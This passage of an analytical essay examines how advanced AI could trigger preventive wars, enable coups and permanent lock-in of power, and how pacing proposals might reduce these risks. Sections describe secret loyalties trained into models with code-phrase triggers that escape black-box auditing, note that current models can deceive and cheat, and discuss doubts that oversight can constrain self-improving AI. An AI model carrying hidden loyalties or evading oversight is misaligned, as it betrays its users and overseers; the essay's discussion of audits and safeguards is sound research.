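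In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested the theory on students in Nanjing. Pairs of players bargained over 10 tokens in each of two stages. In each stage the rising player made an offer, and the declining player could accept it or fight for all 20 tokens. Fighting cost each player 5 tokens. In one version, the declining player's chance of winning fell from 80% to 30% between the stages. Fighting in the first stage was worth 11 tokens on average to the declining player, more than the 10 the rising player could offer in that stage. In another version the chance fell from 70% to 30%, and fighting in the first stage was worth only 9.

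Declining players started a war 56.6% of the time after the larger shift and 41.0% after the smaller one. When the rising player offered all 10 tokens, the rates were 46.8% and 25.1%. Letting the rising player make a binding offer for the second stage lowered the overall rate after the larger shift from 56.6% to 44.3%. These differences support the theory, but it predicts war every time after the larger shift without a binding offer, and never in the other two versions. Many students evidently fought for other reasons, such as resentment of a low offer. The experiment varied the size of the shift but not how long it took.

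A rising state could avoid war by limiting its own future strength. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, notes that states sometimes create demilitarized zones or abandon weapons programmes for this reason. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes an argument by the political scientists Debs and Monteiro that rivals can deter a military build-up in advance if they can fully observe it. On this view, war requires some uncertainty about what the other side is building. AI creates a lot of this uncertainty because the same data centre can serve shoppers or design weapons. A state would also find it much harder to give up a technology its whole economy uses than to give up a missile.

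### What leaders believe about AI

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among the risks of an AI race. If leaders believe AGI would let a rival dominate them, they have a reason to attack before the rival gets it, particularly if the rival can't credibly promise not to use it that way. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND paper, reaches a similar conclusion. According to the newsletter Import AI, it finds that attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets it first.

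Leaders start preventive wars because of shifts in power that they expect, so a false forecast of a sudden takeoff could cause a war even if no shift was coming. A real shift that nobody foresaw would not cause a preventive war.

The risk of war may be highest at an intermediate speed. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice an American lead and respond. If the takeoff lasted only days, China might have no time to attack. Slowing it from days to months could therefore raise the risk of war, though slowing it further, to decades, would lower it.

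The worked example also assumes that war does little damage. If war did 0.6 a year of damage to the declining state, fighting would be worth nothing to it even with a 60% chance of winning, so it would accept its decline. A nuclear war would do far more damage than that. In the Nanjing experiment, raising the cost of fighting from 5 tokens to 9 almost eliminated preventive wars when the rising player made the largest possible first offer. The greater danger may be that leaders look for a less damaging way to stop a rival, such as sabotage, and misjudge how the rival will react.

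### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the temptation to attack preventively could be a source of stability, because it would deter states from making aggressive bids for sole dominance in AI. In their account, any state that made such a bid would face sabotage by its rivals, who could begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, go as far as striking data centres. They call this arrangement *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

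Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that sabotage would slow AI development without halting it, and could escalate. Slowing it might be enough to solve the commitment problem. In the example, sabotage would remove the reason for war if it cut the first year's fall from 30 points to 5.6 and kept later falls within the limit. Escalation is the more serious objection, because a government whose data centres have been sabotaged may think the war has already started.

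Other critics doubt that the threat would work. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence effective. It is unclear what would count as crossing a red line, rivals can see little of each other's progress, and a victim may not know who sabotaged it. MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of superintelligence, likewise finds the proposed red lines unclear and impossible to monitor in *Refining MAIM*. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. For example, satellite photographs of a data centre don't show whether its algorithms have improved.

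*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, because nobody would know when the critical moment had come. Suppose two states each review the other's progress once a month, with a 1% chance each time of wrongly concluding that the moment has come. The chance of at least one false alarm is 70% within five years and 99% within twenty. Not every false alarm would lead to an attack, but the danger grows the longer the standoff lasts. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend it to last for decades. Slower AI progress would weaken the motive for a preventive war, but it could also prolong the standoff and allow more time for mistakes.

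Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If they are right, threats of sabotage will arise whether or not anyone endorses the doctrine, and states would be safer if they told each other in advance what would provoke them. This is a good reason to prepare for such threats, but it doesn't make a rival's progress easier to see.

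RAND researchers propose an alternative called *AGI Rideout*, in which the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without restricting the pace of AI or trying to win the race. These measures reduce the size of the shift instead of its speed. If they kept the declining state's chance of winning at 55% instead of 30%, waiting would be worth up to 5.05 in the example and the state would have no reason to attack. An agreement to slow AI development could have the same effect, if states could verify it.

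### Military decisions faster than human review

Leaders may consider a preventive war for months, but automated weapons raise a more literal problem of reaction time. If two military AI systems each take one second to respond to the other, they can exchange 300 moves in the five minutes an officer needs to review the first. If one system misread a harmless manoeuvre, the two could fire on each other before anyone had checked it.

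Human review has mattered before. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had only minutes to assess a satellite warning of American missiles, and he correctly judged it false.

The United States and China have both endorsed human control of AI in principle. On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's account was broader, calling for AI to remain "always under human control" (quoted in Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

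*Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives a fuller quotation from Bessent, who also said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". If the rule on human control covers only major actions in practice, AI systems could jam radars, disable satellites and move forces by themselves. A president might then have to approve or reject a major strike in the middle of a crisis that no person had chosen to start. Each country would also find it hard to check whether the other's officers were making decisions or just approving what a machine recommended.

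Military AI systems, like other AI systems, would act just as fast after a slow takeoff, so this danger also depends on the end state. Each state would still have a reason to remove human review if a rival's faster weapons could destroy its forces while its officers deliberated. The pressure is weaker for a state whose weapons can survive an attack, because it can wait ten minutes to find out whether a warning is real.

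### Deterrence between two AI powers

Once power stops shifting, the commitment problem disappears. In the sixth year of the example, the declining state is weak but does not expect to get weaker, so the rising state can satisfy it with a little over 0.2 a year. Under the settling test, preventive war is no longer a danger, provided the balance does settle. If each new generation of AI models shifted the balance again, each shift would create a new reason to attack.

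Two other causes of war could last even if both sides had equally advanced AI, and one is the expense of deterrence. Powell shows that states may prefer to fight if deterring each other forever would use more resources than a war would destroy. If two patient states together spent 15% of their resources on weapons every year, and a war would permanently destroy 10%, at least one of them would do better by attacking. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. The United States paid that cost for decades, and neither happened. An AI arms race might be more expensive, but states would do better by fighting only if the war did fairly little damage, which would not be true of a nuclear war.

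A large first-strike advantage is more worrying. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a fight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose each state wins 65% of the time if it attacks first and 35% if the other does, and each loses 0.1 a year by fighting. Each then needs at least 0.55 of the prize to refrain from attacking, and no division can give both that much. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in 1914 apparently believed in such an advantage, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks it more plausible that these advantages make other disputes harder to settle.

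Whether AI would create such an advantage between nuclear powers depends on whether it could destroy a rival's weapons before the rival used them. IAPS thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to do this, partly because states can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks. The attack would also have to be almost perfect. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 nuclear weapons, and the chances were independent, there would still be an 87% chance that at least one survived. But the chances may not be independent, since a new way of tracking submarines might reveal every submarine at once.

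If AI never makes a disarming strike reliable, nuclear deterrence could survive the change, although the cost and the risk of accidents would remain. If AI does make such a strike reliable, the order in which states acquire the ability could matter permanently. The first state to have it could disarm its rivals before they caught up, and no outside power would then be able to resist whoever controlled that state's AI.

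## Seizure of power and rule that cannot be undone

Whoever controls a country's AI systems could also use them against its own people. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to seize power, but elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. AI systems doing the same jobs might obey any order. A small group could then take power with little help and keep it for a very long time.

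The speed of AI development could determine who takes power, because a fast takeoff may give one group a large lead over everyone else. Whether anyone can later remove that group depends on the technology that exists once things have settled. This is the clearest path-dependent argument about AI.

### Taking power with few helpers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways advanced AI could help a small group, or even one person, seize a state. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that obey only the leaders. Somebody could build a hidden loyalty into systems that others rely on. Or a few people could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

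Replacing people with AI matters because a plot with fewer members is less likely to leak. If a coup needs 500 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, the plot has a 0.7% chance of staying secret. If it needs only ten, the chance is 90%. These figures assume that people decide independently, but real officers tend to join whichever side they expect to win, so large coups do sometimes succeed.

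Replacing people with machines doesn't require a sudden lead. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects every country's military to end up wholly dependent on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run militaries. An army automated over forty years would obey a single commander as readily as one automated over four. Slower automation would help only if legislators used the extra time to decide whom the machines should obey.

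According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, an AI model has a *secret loyalty* if somebody has intentionally made it advance a particular party's interests without disclosing this. The simplest kind performs one fixed action when it encounters a trigger, such as a code phrase. A more sophisticated kind would continually assess its circumstances and choose its own ways to help that party. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that people can already train such loyalties into freely downloadable models in a form that escapes *black-box auditing*, in which testers see only a model's answers. The paper also mentions a widely used model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though this doesn't show that anybody intended the behavior.

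The risk from AI models with secret loyalties depends partly on speed, because faster deployment leaves less time for testing. If each month of testing has an independent 30% chance of exposing a secret loyalty, a disloyal model that enters service after one month has a 70% chance of escaping detection, compared with 1.4% after a year. But if the tests can't detect the loyalty at all, more time makes no difference, and the danger remains even after things have settled.

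The damage would be greater if many offices used the same model. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, warns that a few laboratories could multiply their power by subtly biasing the answers that officials in every branch of government receive. Courts and legislatures would find it harder to check the executive if all three took advice from the same biased source.

Exclusive access is the route that depends most on a sudden lead, because an AI strategist is of limited use against opponents who have an equally good one. Cotra reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another, but considers this balance precarious if AI starts to improve itself rapidly. A group that pulled far ahead might not need to win over an existing army. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that one deadly insect-sized drone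 for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar, although the factories needed to build them would be much harder to hide than the hangar.

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that 23% comes from routes in which a head of government takes part. The two most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and the leader of a democracy joining forces with a top AI company.

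Routes involving only company leaders add up to about 8%, mainly because a company has to overcome its own government, which can see the danger coming and has the means to stop it. That obstacle is weaker in a fast takeoff, when officials have less time to notice. The estimates are based on gut feeling and a simple model whose inputs are also gut feeling, so the ranking of the routes is more informative than the total.

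### From a short lead to a large one

A lead of a few months matters more when progress is fast. If capability grows by a factor of *g* each year and a rival is *L* years behind, the leader's advantage is

*g*^*L*

A leader six months ahead of its rival is 1.7 times as capable if *g* is 3, and five times as capable if *g* is 25, the growth rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate for AI research effort.

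The advantage can also widen if the growth rate rises. In a toy example, MacAskill and Moorhouse let every economy follow the curve E = e^(t²), with the leader one unit of time ahead. The leader's economy is then e^(2t+1) times as big as the follower's, which is about 20 times at t = 1 and almost 150 times at t = 2. With ordinary exponential growth, E = e^t, the ratio would stay at about 2.7.

Whether slower progress would shrink the leader's advantage depends on how rivals catch up. Suppose a 25-fold increase in capability takes three years instead of one, and rivals would have been six months behind at the faster pace. If they catch up by hiring the leader's staff, reading its papers or spying on it, they may still be only six months behind, and the leader's advantage falls from a factor of 5 to 1.7. If they have to repeat the research themselves, they fall 18 months behind and the advantage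 is still a factor of 5.

Small differences in growth can also shift power, but much more slowly. The American economy grew by about 3% a year from 1950 to 2020. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that at half that rate, it would have ended up roughly the size of Germany's. Seventy years is long enough for other countries to form alliances or copy what the leader does well.

A leader in AI can try to make a temporary advantage permanent by taking things that others will need later. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it might buy up rare minerals and good sites for power stations, file patents on an unprecedented scale, or build solar farms on the high seas, where ownership is unclear. Russia expanded its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons, and much of its power still comes from that land. There is far more to take in space, since Earth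 receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output.

### Making rule last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could keep an institution and its goals stable for millions of years or more. Those goals could take the form of a detailed constitution, which might include rules for its own amendment. They define a feature of the world as locked in when people were very uncertain about its long-run outcome beforehand and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. A locked-in society can therefore keep changing, but only within a narrow range.

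Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill, describes how a dominant power might use AGI to make its rule permanent. It would train an AGI to understand its constitution and to aim to enforce it. It would design all military and police robots to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building robots that don't. It would also store copies of the AGI in several places and regularly reload the original to check that newer systems still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution instead of asking the Supreme Court.

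Storing copies protects the goals against accidents. A single copy with a 1% chance of destruction each year would have a 37% chance of surviving a century. If the institution keeps five copies and replaces any loss within a year, it loses the goals only if all five fail in the same year. If failures are independent, the chance of this is one in ten billion a year, or 0.01% over a million years. But a war or a rebellion could destroy all five together. If the chance of such an event were even one in a million each year, the goals would have a 63% chance of being lost within a million years.

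Reloading the original stops small changes from adding up. If each generation of officials kept 99% of the previous generation's values, only 37% of the original values would be left after a hundred generations. If the institution instead held every generation to 99% of the original values, the hundredth generation would still have 99% of them.

MacAskill also describes ways people could make their rule or beliefs permanent. Death has always limited how long a ruler's values last, but a ruler might avoid this limit by uploading their mind or training an AI to imitate them. MacAskill imagines Stalin doing this in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A ruler who could design the next generation's preferences wouldn't need to spy on anyone, because the population would sincerely approve of the regime. People might also choose to make their own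 religious or political beliefs impossible to change.

A new ruler wouldn't need all of this technology immediately. MacAskill suggests that a government able to secure its power for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure the next forty, which he calls *lock-in escape velocity*. But longer periods alone are not enough. If the government has a 10% chance of falling in every period, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, and will almost certainly fall eventually. If the chance of falling halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government has an 81% chance of never falling.

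### Rivals, drift and decay

The economist Robin Hanson doubts most of the case for value lock-in in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson observes that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last forever, but in practice it "consistently rots". Nor does immortality remove competition, since it is easy to imagine immortals competing with each other.

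The method that Finnveden and colleagues describe answers part of this objection. Organizations drift partly because new people replace the founders, and an institution that could reload its founders would avoid that. Changes in its surroundings are a harder problem. Old software often fails because the machines and programs around it have changed, even though its own code has not. Similarly, the original AGI would have to judge situations its designers never imagined. If the institution retrained it to understand those situations, it would no longer be a fixed standard.

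MacAskill expects such surprises to become rare as society approaches *technological maturity*, when it has discovered essentially everything it can. The regime would first have to survive all the discoveries made before then.

Hanson also thinks that only an extremely sudden leap in AI could let one power take over the world, and he considers such a leap unlikely. This objection is stronger against the risk of a world government than against the risk of a coup in one country, where a president with an automated army may have no domestic rival left. Foreign rivals could still threaten the regime, but only if they were willing and able to fight it.

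Hanson adds that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. That is a fair objection to the word "forever", but even a thousand years of tyranny would be irreversible for everyone who lived under it.

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as a weak point in his own case that this century could shape the very long-term future, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". The case for lock-in is reasoning about what future technology would allow, with no working example to study.

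### Two stable outcomes

MacAskill compares history to a ball that rolls over hills and eventually settles in a valley. If several groups share power in one valley and a single group has all of it in another, speed could determine which one the ball ends up in.

To see how, imagine a leading group that normally holds 20% of the world's power. Below 50%, the others can combine against it, and each year they undo a tenth of whatever it has gained above 20%. Above 50%, they can no longer stop it, and each year it takes a tenth of the power they have left. Both 20% and 100% are then stable. Now suppose that a lead in AI adds *s* percentage points to the group's share each year. As long as the group stays below 50%, its share after *n* years is

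20 + 10*s* × (1 − 0.9^*n*)

The table shows what happens if the lead adds 60 points in total, over different lengths of time.

| Points added each year | Years the lead lasts | What happens meanwhile | Where the share settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | It peaks at 39% | 20% |
| 3 | 20 | It peaks at 46% | 20% |
| 4 | 15 | It passes 50% in year 14 | 100% |
| 10 | 6 | It passes 50% in year 4 | 100% |

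The total advantage is the same in every row, but the group takes over only if it gains power faster than the others can respond. At three points a year or less, it never passes 50%, however long its lead lasts. These numbers are only illustrative, because power is not a single quantity and nobody knows where the real dividing line is.

The result also depends on shared power being stable. MacAskill thinks it could be if holding territory becomes much easier than conquering it, which might be true of star systems. Shared power could then also lock in an unfair first division of space indefinitely, whether the rule was "finders keepers" or an auction that favoured whoever was richest at the time.

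In *The Governance Problem and the "Pretty Good" X-Risk*, an essay he no longer endorses, Stein-Perlman (2021) was more pessimistic about a world with several powers. He argued that each could misuse AI as a single ruler could, and that they could also fight, compete destructively or miscalculate while threatening one another.

If shared power is unstable, slowing down helps much less. Suppose a world with several powers has a 0.5% chance each year of falling under a single ruler, and no such ruler ever loses power. The chance of single rule is then 39% after a century and over 99% after a millennium. The argument would rest on where things settle, since a slower takeoff would only postpone single rule.

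### Acting before the shift

In this two-outcome model, preventing a seizure of power is much easier than reversing one. When the lead adds four points a year, cutting that to three at the end of year 13 would keep the group below 50% permanently. Once the group is just above 50%, its opponents, who together hold less than half the world's power, would have to push its share down by more than five points a year to get it back below 50%. In reality, the new ruler might also control the courts and inspectors its opponents would need.

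Sharing access to the strongest AI systems works as a safeguard while a lead is forming, but it comes too late if the leading group has already used its advantage to take control. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI developers share these systems with several parties so that no small group has sole use of them. In the two-outcome model, this lowers the number of points the lead adds each year. Giving everyone access could increase the danger from engineered pandemics, so it would be safer to share the most dangerous abilities only with bodies such as courts, legislative committees and independent evaluators.

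Audits for secret loyalties have to come before a government or army adopts a model. They should also come before the model helps build its successors, since it could pass the loyalty on. Kwon and colleagues think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may handle open loyalties, such as instructions a company publishes, but that hidden ones require technical methods. They see one advantage for defenders. A secret loyalty serves somebody in particular, so auditors can check whether a model treats its developer's chief executive, for example, differently from comparable people.

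It also matters who does the auditing. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) says the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, with no public authority to receive the reports or impose penalties. A board might catch a disloyal engineer, but it offers little protection against a plot involving the people who run the company.

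Davidson and colleagues also advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This makes a coup less likely only if no single supplier's systems could overpower the rest. If each supplier's model has a 5% chance of containing a secret loyalty, going from one supplier to three cuts the chance that all the models are disloyal from 5% to about one in 8,000, but raises the chance that at least one is disloyal from 5% to 14%.

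Legal limits on how governments use AI need to be in place before machines replace the people who can refuse unlawful orders, because a leader who had already automated the army could ignore them. A law could require military AI systems to refuse to take part in a coup, and require the consent of both the legislature and the courts before anyone retrains them. If these safeguards held, they would still protect people after AI progress levelled off, so they are more useful against the end-state part of the danger than shared access, which mainly prevents a sudden lead.

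Hanson warns that a central authority strong enough to prevent lock-in could cause it. MacAskill acknowledges this problem in his book and calls it the "lock-in paradox", because preventing a more complete lock-in may require locking in some institutions. A collection of MacAskill's essays from Forethought lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open. For example, a legislature could create an agency to oversee powerful AI systems with a mandate that expires after ten years. The expiry date protects people only if the legislature can still close the agency at that point.

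## Proposals to slow AI development

Many safeguards against these dangers take time to build. Supporters of *pacing*, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, want to provide that time. A slowdown can be a delay until a set date, a lower rate of progress, or a halt that lasts until people meet some condition, such as finding a reliable way to control the next systems.

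Fixed delays and slower development lead to the same end state later, unless people use the extra time to change it. A conditional halt can change the end state itself, because it continues for as long as nobody can meet the condition.

### From a six-month pause to a 14-day wait

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, but the laboratories kept training.

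On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would have no fixed end date and would last until scientists broadly agree that people can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports doing so. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. One signatory, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, said the proposal was not a moratorium in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures.

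"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, has 1,224 signatories from leading AI companies, by Mowshowitz's count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reprints the text. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They don't ask anybody to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

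In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). They called on the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework immediately and to work together until safety progress has demonstrably outpaced the race to build more capable systems.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the same month, Anthropic's chief executive argues for slowing AI progress rather than halting it (Amodei, 2026). Each leading company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to doing without waiting for anyone else. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

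In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and the government could block the training or use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. It would also set a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

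For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. It has also delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic decided the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security than was in place at the time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary, so the delay is partly conditional, with January as a provisional date.

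### What a condition covers

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He likens Amodei's proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 when the driver needs to stop. A slower car still reaches the edge eventually, but slowing down helps if the fog is lifting or the passengers are drawing a map.

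The second condition in the 2025 statement, public consent, covers more dangers than the first, scientific agreement that a superintelligence would be safe and controllable. Scientists might agree on that even if the superintelligence would leave most workers with very low wages or give its owners overwhelming power. The public could still refuse its consent on those grounds.

The state lawmakers' condition, read literally, compares how fast safety and capability are advancing. Suppose researchers can reliably control systems up to level 50 on some scale, and the best systems are at level 100. If safety then advances by ten levels a year and capability by five, the condition is met immediately, but the gap takes ten years to close. A condition about the size of the remaining gap would protect people better.

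### How much time a waiting period buys

The biggest question in the pacing debate is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI, according to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement*. Amodei's waiting period would do this, but a laboratory doesn't stop work during the wait. It goes on using its previous model, so it loses only the difference between the two. If the new model makes research *k* times as fast as the old one did, a wait of *w* days delays progress by

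*w* × (1 − 1/*k*)

days, provided the next model isn't ready before the wait ends. With a 60-day wait, the delay is about five days if the new model speeds up research by 10%, and 30 days if it doubles the speed. The rule therefore has most effect when AI is greatly accelerating its own development. This is what Amodei wants from it, and he compares it to the control rod in a nuclear reactor.

However large the leap, each model is delayed by less than the full wait. Häggström assumes, as an optimistic case, that six more generations separate today's models from the critical level. If each generation doubled the speed of research, 14-day waits would delay progress by 42 days in total, and 60-day waits by 180 days.

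Detailed simulations give delays of similar length. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI takeoff from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide distributions.

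In his September essay, Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities. If delay grew in proportion to the wait, Gould and Bostock's 60-day result implies that a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days after every model. An agency could impose that wait under Amodei's proposal, but it would have to use its discretion almost from the start.

The rule's effect also depends on what counts as a new model. Lifland generously assumes that every incremental improvement counts. If the rule applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", a company could release a series of small upgrades and never have to wait.

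Lifland estimates that the six-week training pause will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since Anthropic may lose part of its lead without much changing when dangerous AI arrives. The company also gets six weeks to secure the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that a thief would need in order to copy it.

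### Loss of control, misuse and economic disruption

In the September essay, Amodei names three kinds of risk: losing control of AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. More time would help with all three, but to very different degrees.

For loss of control, the benefit of a slowdown depends on what researchers learn during it. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He says that studying the weak models of that period to learn about dangerous ones was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers now have plenty to study. He argues that a year or two of alignment research on these models could greatly reduce the risk.

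Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. How fast research lowers the risk is disputed, and neither side gives a measured rate. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by Mowshowitz, doubts that security measures or human oversight could constrain AI systems once they were rapidly improving themselves. If he is right, even a ten-year delay spent on better security would achieve little.

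AI may also help safety researchers make use of a delay. According to one comment that Mowshowitz quotes, a year's pause at GPT-2 would have changed nothing, but six extra months might now be decisive because AI agents have made the best safety researchers so much faster. A delay is most useful if those researchers keep their best tools. The 14-day rule allows this because it restricts only research aimed at capabilities.

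Time alone does more against cyberattacks than against engineered pandemics, because maintainers and users keep installing patches without needing new discoveries. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman made this argument when he said that developers might need to slow down to give society "enough time" to "harden", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Extra time helps against engineered pandemics only if somebody uses it to work on stockpiles, clean air and DNA screening. Slowing development of the best models also doesn't stop their existing abilities from getting cheaper and spreading to more people.

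Economic disruption takes place over years, so a delay of a few months makes little difference. In the earlier example, employers dismiss about 38 of every 100 workers when an occupation halves in three years. Extending the decline by Gould and Bostock's 126 days saves only one of those 38 jobs. Postponing the start of the decline by the same period saves none, though it gives workers four more months' notice. If machines eventually make nearly all human labour cheap, wages settle at the same level after any delay, but governments could use the time to decide who will own the machines or how to share the income from them.

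### When faster progress lowers the total risk

Slowing down can also increase danger, because civilization may spend longer in a dangerous condition. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of state risk, where the yearly danger depends only on the level of technology, the total risk X is the sum, over all levels, of

yearly danger at that level × years spent there

and the chance of surviving is e^(−X). Suppose civilization has to pass through a stage with a yearly danger of 1%, and the stage normally takes 20 years. X is then 0.20 and the chance of survival is 82%. At twice the speed the chance is 90%, and at half the speed it is 67%. If civilization stops for good in the middle of the stage, its chance of surviving falls to 37% after a century and keeps falling towards zero.

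Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the impression that faster progress raises total risk an "illusion of risky growth". Faster progress brings the dangerous stage closer, so the yearly risk may rise in the near future even as the total falls. Someone who cares mainly about the next few years could therefore want a slowdown that makes long-run survival less likely.

In the model, a good policymaker strengthens this effect. People who expect faster growth have more to lose, so they spend more on safety even before they are richer. This could outweigh the added danger of running risky experiments at the same time instead of one after another.

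The stage at which AI development pauses matters as much as the length of the pause. A 20-year pause carries about a 2% chance of catastrophe if the yearly risk is 0.1%, and about 18% if it is 1%. This is a reason to pause before AI can help novices make pathogens rather than just afterwards, unless the pause gives defenders time to build protection.

The model is a poor guide to a step risk such as creating superintelligence, where the value of waiting depends on how quickly safety research advances.

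### How long waiting pays

Suppose launching superintelligence today carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and each year of delay removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk. Other dangers, such as nuclear war, carry a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year, which a successful launch would end. The first year of waiting lowers the launch risk by one percentage point and adds only 0.2 points of risk from other dangers, so it is clearly worthwhile. After 15 years the launch risk is down to 2.06%. Another year would lower it by 0.21 points and add 0.20 points of other risk, so waiting longer would have almost no net benefit.

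| Years of waiting | Step risk at launch | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | The same chance if the step risk stays at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 5.9% | 93.2% | 89.1% |
| 15 | 2.1% | 95.0% | 87.3% |
| 30 | 0.4% | 93.8% | 84.8% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 90.4% | 81.4% |

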